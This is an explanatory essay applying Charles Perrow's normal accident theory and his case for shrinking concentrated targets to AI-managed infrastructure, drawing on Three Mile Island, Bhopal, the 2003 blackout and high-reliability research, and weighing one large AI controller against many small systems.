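# Shrinking concentrated targets as a safeguard for AI-managed infrastructure

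## Why some accidents cannot be prevented, and what "concentration" means

Normal accident theory, from the sociology of organizations, is the view that certain technologies will have serious accidents from time to time, however carefully people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he argued that because some disasters will happen anyway, societies should shrink what a disaster can destroy. That advice bears on whether companies that run power grids, chemical plants and communications networks should use a few large systems or many small ones when they hand more control to artificial intelligence (AI).

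### Three Mile Island

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate this one. Investigators at the time usually blamed a faulty machine or a careless operator.

At the plant, in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to a second loop of water, which boiled and drove the turbine. On 28 March 1979 the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked past some seals and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left shut two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. The heat could not escape, so pressure rose around the core and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then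 have closed, but it stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it had shut. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teaching summary of Perrow's book, puts all these failures within the first thirteen seconds.

The same valve had failed once before at the same reactor, when operators had no easy way to check its position. Perrow (1981) explains in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* that the misleading light was a cheap remedy for this problem. It showed whether the control room had sent the valve a signal to close, but not whether the valve had actually closed.

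The reactor also had no instrument for measuring the water level in the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the operators judged that level from the pressurizer, a tank connected to the core's cooling loop. The pressurizer looked full, so they assumed that water covered the core, but the core was losing water through the open valve. They had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, about a third of the coolant escaped, and over half the core melted.

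In his 2001 encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The staff could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced a situation that neither the operators nor the experts who arrived to help could understand in time.

Perrow attributes this to two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, which means that its parts could affect one another in unplanned ways that operators could not readily see. An assembly line has little of this, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant has a good deal, because its designers save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in either stage shows up in both. The second property is tight coupling, which means that one failure spreads quickly because there is little slack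 and little room for delay or substitution. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while some other manufacturers' designs allowed fifteen or thirty.

A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but someone can always find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a normal accident, or system accident. "Normal" means that the accident is built into the system, not that it is frequent. In most accidents, a part fails and the consequences follow in an order that engineers had anticipated. Perrow guessed that perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the accidents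 US nuclear plants reported each year were system accidents.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questions Perrow's classification of the accident as unpreventable, and an earlier incident gives that doubt some support. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection of water. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then warned in a memo that other plants should be told about the mistake. Departments were still passing the memo around when the accident it described happened at Three Mile Island, so a faster response might have prevented it.

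Perrow replied that warnings always outnumber accidents, and that people learn which warning mattered only afterwards. He also argued that an instruction helps only if operators can tell which accident they are in. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer sent out new instructions. Some months later they proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer changed them back to something close to the old ones. Three Mile Island shows very well how small failures combine, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented that particular accident.

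### The dilemma of control

Complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of control. When small faults interact in unexpected ways, the people closest to the equipment are best placed to work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. When trouble in one part spreads to the next within seconds, that freedom is dangerous, because only the top of the organization can see the state of the whole system. The staff below then have to carry out instructions that were analysed in advance.

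Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to be both centralized and decentralized. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and made matters worse. If they had improvised, they might have made a different mistake, and an untested action in such a plant can do great harm. He found that risky systems mostly leaned too far towards central control, which suited their designers and managers. He granted, though, that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages. The only solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make the systems less efficient. Researchers who study high reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, reply that central goals and a strong common culture can coexist with local decisions.

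Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, think the theory applies to AI. They argue that making a system's AI components more complex, or giving them a wider role, makes the system harder for its operators to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. On the other hand, a single AI controller might escape the dilemma by watching an entire grid while still acting at each substation faster than any person could. Perrow's reasoning suggests that such a controller would still have to make sense of combinations its designers had not imagined, using instruments that may mislead it, and that the people supervising it would understand even less than the operators did in 1979. Both arguments are inferences, because Perrow's evidence came from people in control rooms.

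### From whether to how large

In 1984 Perrow sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of their alternatives. He wanted society to abandon those with high potential for catastrophe and inexpensive alternatives, among which he counted nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would have restricted some marine transport and DNA research. He thought people should tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

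That December, a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, released a cloud of toxic gas. Perrow puts the toll at 4,000 to 10,000 deaths. He did not regard Bhopal as a normal accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. He was struck that hundreds of plants capable of the same kind of disaster had operated for decades, yet there had been only one Bhopal. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a catastrophe requires a large volume of poison, the wrong wind, people living close by who get no warning, and a poor emergency response, all at the same time.

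Owners and governments cannot control the wind, but they do choose how much poison to store in one place and how near to a town. So even if safeguards cannot rule out an accident, people can still limit how large it could become. By 2001 Perrow was proposing smaller, less tightly coupled operations farther from dense populations, including for the chemical plants he had placed in his mildest category in 1984.

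Operations grow large because of economies of scale, meaning that each unit of output costs less as an operation grows. Perrow's example is American nuclear power, where the electricity industry took a smaller, safer navy reactor design and scaled it up to make power more cheaply, in his judgement to an unsafe level. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the world had about 500 reactor-years of operating experience, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one there.

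In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) looks back on his work and argues that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks all do more damage where hazardous substances, populations or political power have accumulated. He came to use "target" for anything whose failure or destruction would do great harm, whatever the cause. The argument about size therefore no longer depends on the claim that some accidents are unavoidable, since a flood or a negligent manager could also cause the harm.

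Safety engineers dispute Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call him needlessly pessimistic. They say the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, or adding backups, and they agree with him that backups add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and led to a partial meltdown. But engineers can also use less hazardous materials, simplify a design or decouple its parts, and a ship's owner can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. This is a serious objection to the word "inevitable", but it hardly affects the case for smaller targets, since Perrow also wanted to remove hazardous material and loosen the links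 between parts.

### Sites, ownership and the control layer

Perrow writes about concentrations of substances, people and power. Equipment controlled over a network requires a further distinction, which Perrow does not make, between physical sites, ownership and the control layer, meaning the software, models and operators that direct the equipment. Each of the three can be concentrated while the others are spread out. In Perrow's history of American business, for example, railroad tracks ran across the whole country, but by 1910 mergers had reduced hundreds of railroad companies to four.

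Rooftop solar panels show that the control layer can be separate from the other two. A panel produces direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that houses and grids use. The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) calls the inverter the "brain" of an installation and notes that modern inverters usually connect to the internet, which lets someone elsewhere control them.

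In Hawaii in 2015, about 51,000 customers had solar systems tied to the islands' grids. Greentech Media's *Can Microinverters Stabilize Hawaii’s Shaky Grid?* reported that some three-fifths of those systems used small inverters from a single company, Enphase, with one behind each panel. There were more than 800,000 of these devices on roughly 30,000 properties, all in contact with Enphase's monitoring and control servers. The power source was highly dispersed by number of sites or customers, but Enphase was able to change the devices' behavior remotely to suit the needs of the grid. Fairley's *800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu—in One Day* reported that the change was made within a day. Enphase estimated that it could save tens of millions of dollars in upgrade costs.

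This was a good outcome, and it didn't need AI. Controlling many devices through one channel brings economies of scale, as building a large power station does. But a channel that can deliver a useful change to 800,000 devices in a day can deliver a faulty one just as fast. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once, however far apart they are. The IEA adds that attackers could hide malicious software in a manufacturer's update, and it thinks the consequences could range from local disruption to lengthy blackouts.

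As the year 2000 approached, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring down one system after another. Plenty of small failures occurred, but they stayed isolated. Perrow found this very reassuring and concluded that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to each other. A shared control layer can tighten that coupling, so that thousands of previously unconnected roofs act, for some purposes, as a single machine.

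A single control layer can reach far more power in Europe than it did in Hawaii. The Hawaiian systems totaled an estimated 140 megawatts, or four to five kilowatts per property. Euronews (2025), citing an industry study, reported that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, and that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have serious implications for the European grid. If each roof had a system of the Hawaiian size, 3 gigawatts would be about 650,000 roofs.

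A regulator who looks only for large sites will miss this kind of concentration. The IEA expects the European Union's 2026 funding restrictions on inverters from "high-risk" countries to apply to large solar farms but not to most rooftop systems. The industry study, SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, addresses the control layer directly. It proposes that companies control pooled rooftop systems only from places whose security the EU judges equivalent to its own. This rule would not require anyone to remove panels or change who owns them.

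## The case for shrinking targets

In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow (2007) starts with organizations rather than machines, and he argues that every organization is an imperfect tool. Its members make mistakes, and people inside and outside it use it for purposes other than its official one. Executives sometimes require unsafe practices to raise profits. The regulators who should stop them get their budgets from Congress, whose members rely on the same industries for campaign money. Perrow wants stronger regulation, but he does not expect it to be enough.

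Union Carbide's conduct after Bhopal is one of Perrow's examples. The company inspected its similar plant at Institute, West Virginia, and called conditions there exemplary. Federal inspectors also judged the plant safe. Union Carbide still spent about $5 million on improvements, mostly on a system to detect leaks and predict where the gas would drift. Eight months after Bhopal, operators at Institute moved a toxic chemical into a standby tank without knowing that the tank would heat it. The temperature alarm was out of service, the level indicator was broken, and nobody had programmed the new detection system to react to that chemical. The tank blew, and about 135 people went to hospital. The inspectors returned and found hundreds of willful violations. Perrow thinks inspections reveal little, because inspectors judge a plant by whether it has just had an accident.

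Perrow is no more hopeful about what happens after a disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was a model organization in the mid-1990s. The government later moved it into the new Department of Homeland Security, cut its budget for natural disasters and gave senior posts to political appointees with no experience. Perrow thinks governments should still work hard at preventing disasters, limiting the damage and responding to them, but he objects that they then leave the target in place. The Mississippi flood of 1993 destroyed at least 10,000 homes. FEMA bought 7,700 properties so that the land could absorb water again, but by 2005 developers had built 28,000 new homes on land that the flood had covered.

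*Thinking about disaster*, a 2011 post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes a passage from the book's last chapter. In it, Perrow says that our failure to protect ourselves is partly inevitable, because organizations have limits, but that we could have avoided the rest by making the targets smaller.

Perrow says in the book that he would recommend all the same changes if the terrorist threat disappeared. He had already urged governments in *Shrink the Targets* (Perrow, 2006) to concentrate on natural disasters and industrial accidents, which he considered more frequent and more destructive than terrorism.

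### How power permits the other concentrations

Perrow names three kinds of concentration. Concentrations of energy include explosives, poisons, dry woodland and the water behind dams. Concentrations of population are dangerous in places such as floodplains, and more so where people live beside stores of hazardous material. During the 1993 flood, water threatened more than fifty St. Louis propane tanks holding over a million gallons of gas. Concentrations of economic and political power include the large electricity companies, Microsoft's hold on computer operating systems, and the few big producers of beef and milk.

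He thinks concentrated power allows the other two. Large companies press for weaker rules, weaker rules let them keep more hazardous material in one place, and those places tend to be heavily populated. A chemical safety bill that Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey proposed in 2002 shows part of this process. It would have required chemical plants to store less hazardous material and try to use safer substances. A Senate committee adopted the bill unanimously. More than thirty trade associations then signed a letter opposing it, seven committee members reversed their position within a month, and the bill died.

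Corporate power explains the concentration of population less well. By Perrow's own account, Americans moved to the coast as they grew richer. Subsidized insurance and federal money for rebuilding made this cheaper, and local governments that wanted growth encouraged it. These causes are political, but they don't require a few powerful corporations.

Ben Wisner reviewed the book in *A web of disasters waiting to occur* (Times Higher Education, 2007) and objected that Perrow never explains why power is becoming more concentrated. That is a little harsh, since Perrow blames deregulation, weak antitrust enforcement and campaign finance, though these explain what allowed companies to merge better than why they wanted to. Wisner also regretted that Perrow had stopped calling for society to abandon its most dangerous systems, but he overlooked a passage in which Perrow suggests that the United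 States could phase out its nuclear plants in about a decade.

### Chemicals: smaller stocks and milder substances

Doubling the capacity of a chemical plant raises its capital cost by only about 60 percent, so each unit of capacity costs a fifth less. Perrow cites a study that found plants grew fivefold in size between 1957 and 1982. He assumes that storage grew as well, though he could find no figures for it. He also cites 1993 work by Nicholas Ashford and colleagues, who found that among primary chemical producers, accidental releases from storage were six times as large as those from valves and pipes, the next worst source.

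Perrow therefore concentrates on what companies keep in their tanks. He does not expect the government to break up big chemical firms or make them replace one large plant with several small ones. He wants them to store less and to choose less dangerous substances, and he gives examples of companies that did so:

- DuPont found a way to avoid storing 40,000 to 50,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. It planned to make the chemical and use it immediately, with no more than two pounds on the site at any time.
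- Rohm and Haas changed from making a product in batches to making it continuously, which cut its stock of toxic material from 3,000 gallons to 50.
- The Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, D.C., replaced chlorine gas with bleach within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, at an expected cost of 25 to 50 cents per customer per year.

These cases show that some sites could remove most of a hazard cheaply. But they are success stories that Perrow took from Ashford's team and a campaign group, and they don't show what the same change would cost other sites. He admits there are only dozens of such examples and the country needs thousands. In a union survey, fewer than 17 percent of chemical facilities had made fundamental changes of this kind, and most of the measures companies had taken were guards and other security. Ashford doubted that spreading stocks among more sites would reduce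 the risk, because the chemicals might then be transported more, but Perrow rejects this as a general rule.

American railroads carry chlorine in tank cars that hold 90 tons each, often through the middle of cities. Perrow calls these cars weapons of mass destruction that terrorists would not need to smuggle in. In July 2001, a sixty-car train whose cargo included hydrochloric acid caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore. If one car had held 90 tons of chlorine, an estimated 1.5 million people could have been at risk.

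According to Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, Perrow's book recommends that companies route chemical shipments by rail away from large cities and make each shipment smaller. Stockton found neither remedy in the federal government's security plan for freight rail. Federal officials had proposed secure storage areas, faster movement and fewer unattended cars, none of which would make the loads smaller.

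Figures such as one and a half million need careful reading because they count everyone the gas could reach as "at risk". Chemical companies pointed out, and federal agencies agreed, that a cloud would probably spread in a cone and miss most of the surrounding area. Congress's auditors replied that the official worst cases assumed a leak from only one tank, although a real accident might disable others.

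A leak at Festus, Missouri, in 2002 was much less deadly than the worst cases. A supplier had delivered a hose made of the wrong metal. It burst after 59 days, and four of the five emergency valves failed to close completely. Over about three hours, 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped, roughly a quarter of what a 90-ton rail car holds. A light wind carried most of the gas away from nearby homes, but 63 neighbors sought medical checks and three stayed in hospital overnight. The accident supports Perrow's claim that ordinary organizations make ordinary mistakes with dangerous things.

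### Electricity: owners, distance and local control

Apart from nuclear plants, Perrow worries less about individual power stations than about the companies that own them and the lines that connect them. For most of the twentieth century, Americans got their electricity from local monopolies overseen by local regulators. These monopolies kept spare generating capacity and used the lines to their neighbors mainly in emergencies. Laws and rulings from 1992 onward made it easier for the companies to merge and for traders to sell power over long distances. Between 1992 and 2000, the ten largest investor-owned utilities increased their share of all investor-owned utilities' generating capacity from 36 to 54 percent.

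In Communications of the ACM, Perrow argues that this weakened local control, and that local authorities had been more likely to insist on maintenance and investment. Long-distance trade also put more strain on lines that engineers had designed for occasional use. After the Supreme Court confirmed in 2000 that owners must open their lines to competitors, the number of times operators had to shift power off an overloaded line rose sixfold in two months. Heavier use ties distant regions together more tightly, so a fault in one is more likely to reach another.

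His remedies are to restrict long-distance sales until the grid can carry them safely, to use antitrust law against the largest companies, and to enforce strict standards for transmission. He claims that breaking up the industry would hardly reduce its efficiency. As evidence, he notes that some gas turbines are most efficient at 400 megawatts and others work efficiently at 10, whereas stations once needed 1,000 megawatts to achieve economies of scale. This is a good argument for smaller power stations, but it doesn't settle whether smaller companies would be as efficient, since one company can own many small stations.

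Perrow also says that deregulation failed to lower electricity prices, which rose by 9 percent between 1993 and 2004. Consumer prices in general rose by about 30 percent over those years, so unless his figure already allows for inflation, electricity became cheaper compared with other things.

Amory and Hunter Lovins had made a similar case about energy in *Brittle Power* (1982). They argued that large power stations, pipelines and long transmission lines made the American energy supply easy to disrupt by accident or sabotage. They recommended using less energy and producing it in many smaller, more varied installations close to the people who needed it. Their proposal dealt mainly with equipment, while Perrow gave much more attention to ownership and political influence. He credits Stephen Flynn's *America the Vulnerable* (2004) as one of the few books to consider reducing vulnerability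 itself.

### The internet and Windows

Perrow admired the internet as a vast, decentralized and resilient system, but he saw two threats to it. One was mergers among internet service providers. He wanted the government to regulate these providers as common carriers, which must serve all users on equal terms. The other threat was the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

The US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security relied heavily on Microsoft products, and the business software that helped run critical infrastructure increasingly did too. Perrow warns in Communications of the ACM that this reliance exposed essential services to software errors and hackers. He argues that if there were more operating systems to choose from, the people running these services could pick the most reliable and secure. His use of the word "monoculture" in the book suggests a second benefit of variety, which is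 that a flaw in one system would not affect computers running another. Later disputes about software diversity mostly concern this second benefit.

Stockton found that the gap between Perrow's views and federal policy was even wider for information technology than for railroads. The government's security plan for information technology did not propose reducing Microsoft's dominance, and Microsoft was helping officials develop their policies.

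Windows, which Perrow treats as a concentration of economic power, is also a concentration in the control layer, because computers with many different owners share its faults. Of his examples, it is the closest to many power companies using the same AI model, though this comparison is an inference, since Perrow was writing about operating systems.

### What he would leave alone

Perrow does not think every target can shrink. Little can be done about existing dams, and people will go on living in earthquake zones. Small communities are no safer from an epidemic, because disease spreads between them. He also says the size of the target doesn't matter for biological and radiological weapons, because they can devastate such a wide area.

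He makes a partial exception for nuclear power. In Communications of the ACM he accepts that nobody can split up or downsize the 103 reactors then operating in the United States. Antitrust action could still reduce their owners' political power and so make strict regulation easier. In the book he goes further and suggests phasing the plants out, but this would replace them with other sources of energy rather than make them smaller.

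After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Perrow applied his argument to where companies put reactors. He notes in *来自福岛的教训* ("Lessons from Fukushima") that the site had six reactors and that its owner planned to add two. One earthquake and tsunami could cut off outside power and flood the emergency supply for all of them. He claims that this increased the danger sixfold, and that dispersing the reactors would have cost little. The figure makes sense as a count of the reactors one flood could reach, but it does not measure how likely an accident was, and he does not estimate the cost of dispersal.

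### Networks in place of large firms

Breaking up a large organization would achieve little if the pieces could not work together. Perrow's alternative is a network of small, independent organizations that share what they need. In his hypothetical example, a machine-tool maker that runs short of a part buys some from a neighboring firm, and another week it sells parts to that neighbor. If this happens often, the firms agree on common standards, and one of them may specialize in handling the exchanges.

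He thinks such networks are efficient because members can use one another's capacity and share research costs. They are reliable because others can fill in when one member fails, and because no member grows powerful enough to exploit the rest. They also limit the damage from bad management. *Thinking about disaster* includes his remark that "smaller organizations have a smaller potential for harm."

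A network still needs some coordination at the top. Perrow contrasts a network of this kind with a merely fragmented system such as American road transport, where a truck driver needed a dozen or more stickers to cross the country because the toll authorities had not agreed on one.

Perrow's main evidence is the electricity grid before deregulation. Utilities connected their lines voluntarily, without a central authority planning the grid. They charged one another roughly what the service cost and paid for a joint research institute, while regional councils set common standards. More than three thousand local utilities belonged to a structure with only about five levels. Perrow was struck by how rarely the grid failed on a large scale.

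But these utilities were monopolies, not small competing firms, and Perrow says they could cooperate precisely because they did not have to compete on price. Some charged more than twice as much as others, often without good reason, and some had too much influence over their local regulators. The old grid is therefore good evidence that many owners can run one system together, but weaker evidence that small competing firms could run something as dangerous as a chemical plant or as interconnected as a grid.

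Perrow also considers a proposal by the engineer Massoud Amin for controlling the equipment in such a network. Amin wanted to give every generator, transformer and other component on the grid its own "intelligent agent," which would learn from experience, keep its equipment within safe limits and cooperate with the other agents. He believed no central authority could manage so many interactions in real time. Perrow finds the idea attractive because the grid would come close to organizing itself.

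Perrow became more cautious about Amin's agents because of the energy company Enron. In May 1999, one of its traders scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a California line that could carry 15. The state's automated system responded as designed, offering to pay suppliers to take power off the line. Electricity prices rose by 70 percent that afternoon. A human operator noticed the request and called to ask about it, but by one account Enron still made $10 million that day. It later paid a $25,000 fine. Perrow concluded that people could program the agents to commit fraud. Spreading control among many agents prevents any one of them from directing the whole grid, but it does not stop their owners from using them to cheat.

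### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for up to four days. Perrow uses this blackout as his main example of what had gone wrong with the grid.

That day, staff at the organization that coordinated the Midwestern grid had to switch off a program that estimated the grid's condition. An engineer corrected the problem but went to lunch without turning the program back on. About 45 minutes later, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working and gave no sign that it had stopped. Its backup failed too. One of FirstEnergy's lines then failed, in part because the company had not trimmed the trees properly, and three more shorted out on branches. The operators still saw nothing wrong on their computers and understood what was happening only when their own building lost power. By then, failures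 were spreading across the region in a cascade that took seven minutes.

Perrow describes this as a normal accident, but he also blames deregulation. FirstEnergy had cut maintenance spending, and long-distance trade had put more stress on the whole grid.

The joint US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout put more weight on what particular organizations had failed to do that day. In its 2004 final report, it listed four groups of causes. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood the weaknesses of the local system. FirstEnergy's operators had not realized that conditions were getting worse. The company had not kept trees away from its lines. The organizations overseeing the wider grid had not given effective help as events unfolded. The investigators also found that the grid was still reliable at 3:05 that afternoon, about an hour before the cascade. They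 therefore ruled out earlier conditions, including heavy flows of power to Canada, as direct causes.

The two accounts agree on a good deal. Both blame poor maintenance, and the task force wanted Congress to replace voluntary reliability standards with compulsory ones. Perrow took this as a silent admission that deregulation had failed. He complained that the investigators had put off asking whether deregulation contributed to the blackout, and he was right that their work could not settle it. They explained why FirstEnergy's lines failed and why nobody noticed, but not why the company had spent so little on trimming trees.

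Other evidence about deregulation is mixed. The country had 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s, affecting an average of 355,000 customers each, and 58 in the second half, as deregulation took hold, affecting an average of 410,000. But demand for electricity grew by 35 percent that decade while capacity grew by only 18 percent, and Perrow concedes that this alone could explain large failures. Cascades also happened before deregulation. A relay with a faulty setting started the great blackout of 1965, when local monopolies still ran the grid that Perrow admired.

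The event therefore strongly supports Perrow's claim that organizations will fail in ordinary ways and that weak regulators will not stop them. It gives much less support to dividing the industry among more owners. FirstEnergy and the regional coordinator were already separate organizations, and part of the trouble was that neither could clearly see what was happening on the other's equipment. More companies would have meant more boundaries of that kind.

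The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand because a local fault could spread so far. The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the cascade by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time.

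## The case for large, well-protected systems

People who favor large systems can argue that an operator that spent more on tree crews, tested backups and trained staff might well have prevented the 2003 blackout. Small operators often cannot afford these things, so on this view a large operator will fail less often, even if each failure does more harm. FirstEnergy complicates the argument because it was already a large company and hadn't spent the money.

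### Organizations that rarely fail

Much of the evidence that people can run hazardous technology safely comes from research on high reliability organizations. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that could easily have had disasters but seldom did. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts quotes Weick as recalling that Perrow's theory had invited a counterargument.

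The group chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names PG&E's management of its grid as the third case. Roberts's later history names the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant instead.

Carriers were the most surprising of the three. Planes land on a short, moving deck beside fuel and live bombs, and much of the crew is young and inexperienced. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months. The researchers expected a strict military hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger. He did not need permission, and nobody punished him if he was wrong.

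Roberts reports that the organizations studied made routine decisions through the hierarchy, but in emergencies decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Managers watched and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. This arrangement partly answers Perrow's dilemma of control.

The carriers also relied heavily on redundancy. A landing plane catches a cable, and four engines below deck absorb the pull. Separate teams set each engine by hand for the plane's weight and speed, while up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the communications network. In April 1987 the carrier Enterprise recorded its 250,000th such landing, so its crews had made about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced officers and chiefs guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven such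 serious errors in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million.

A system can have redundancy without a second copy of everything. On an aircraft carrier, some units normally work below full capacity so that they can take over another unit's tasks. Many officers and senior sailors know several jobs besides their own. The crew also trains continually, partly because so many of its members are new.

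Weick later did much to turn these observations into general advice. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists five maxims from his work with Kathleen Sutcliffe: notice weak signals of trouble, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise. PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019) summarizes his 1987 argument that an organization needs enough variety among its people to match the complexity of the technology they run.

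These researchers' findings lend some support to large systems, although none of them set out to defend size itself. A large system can more easily pay for training, spare capacity and extra people to watch for mistakes. A large fleet also has experience, which money alone can't buy quickly. Long-serving chief petty officers take what they have learned from one ship to similar ones, and a navy with a single carrier would have nowhere to send them. The 1987 article predicted that the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would probably lose lives in the process.

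The Berkeley team also saw that an organization can easily lose some of this reliability. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

### Sagan's challenge

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the Berkeley group's ideas and Perrow's against the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents. Sagan described the Berkeley group's view fairly, writing that its supporters believed a well-designed organization could make up for people's known weaknesses and did not expect people to be perfectly rational.

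In *The limits of safety*, Sagan used formerly classified archives to show that nuclear operations had been much less safe than they looked. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew into the area covered by Soviet warning systems. Air Force officers tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. An unstable pilot turned on both arming switches on his plane's bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led some pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under attack.

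A conference abstract of the same research, *Limits of safety* (1995), gives three reasons why such organizations cannot become perfectly safe. First, in a complex organization, an added safety device often creates a hidden fault that can disable several safeguards at once. Second, these organizations are tightly coupled. Third, people protect their own interests, which limits what the organization learns from accidents and near misses.

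A bomber crash near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 illustrates the first reason. The Air Force kept an armed B-52 flying near its early-warning radar there as a backup, so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if the radar went silent. The plane caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar station, commanders could have lost the radar and its backup together, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

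*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's judgment that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He blamed limits that every organization has, not military incompetence. In *On the Brink*, he later argued that no sensible goal for the American arsenal required keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Reducing the number to that level would loosen the coupling and would not require making the organization more reliable.

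Dulac and colleagues criticize the Berkeley research on different grounds. They say the organizations it describes were never both complex and tightly coupled, so their good safety records do not refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept planes far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. La Porte himself had written, with Paula Consolini, that people in these organizations knew almost all the technical aspects of their work.

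NASA's Space Shuttle program, by contrast, could not wait for complete knowledge before it launched, even though NASA was large and had many skilled people. Engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the external tank during launch, and they still did not fully understand why. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with problems that nobody had fully resolved.

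Dulac and colleagues also doubt that carriers are especially safe, because landing on one has a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities. The million correct settings on Enterprise don't contradict this, because setting the engines is only one task in a landing.

Roberts concedes two further weaknesses. Most researchers in the field choose organizations that already seem reliable, so they cannot tell whether unreliable ones follow the same practices. The original team also studied parts of larger organizations, which can be unsafe even when those parts are safe. For example, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded at San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. Roberts lists the explosion among recent failures of reliability.

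The research is still good evidence that careful organizations can do some hazardous jobs with very few errors, but it is much weaker evidence for concentration. Air traffic control, one of its best examples, is a large organization that keeps the parts of its system separate.

### What one AI controller could add

Central AI control could offer some advantages that better management cannot. The arguments for it are mostly inferences from how networks behave, and they apply to the control layer regardless of who owns the equipment.

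One advantage of a large system is that it can monitor the whole network. In the 2003 blackout, a single system that took measurements from both FirstEnergy and the regional coordinator might have detected the danger after the first line failures, and could have cut demand without waiting for one control room to telephone another.

A large system also gains more experience of rare events. Suppose a fault strikes a typical utility once in fifty years. Most of the utility's operators will retire without seeing it. A system that ran a hundred such utilities would record about two cases a year, and it could apply what it learned from one utility to all the others. The carrier fleet spread experience in a similar way by moving its chiefs from ship to ship, but software can pass on a lesson much faster.

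A central controller can also use a surplus in one place to cover a shortage in another. For example, ten districts might each typically misjudge their need for power by 100 megawatts in either direction. If each must cover its own typical error, they need 1,000 megawatts of reserve in total. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the typical error for all ten together is only about 316 megawatts (100 times the square root of ten). Shared among the districts, the same 1,000 megawatts would protect them all against much rarer shortages. The benefit shrinks if one heat wave hits every district at once, or if the lines between them cannot carry the power, which was Perrow's worry about long-distance trade.

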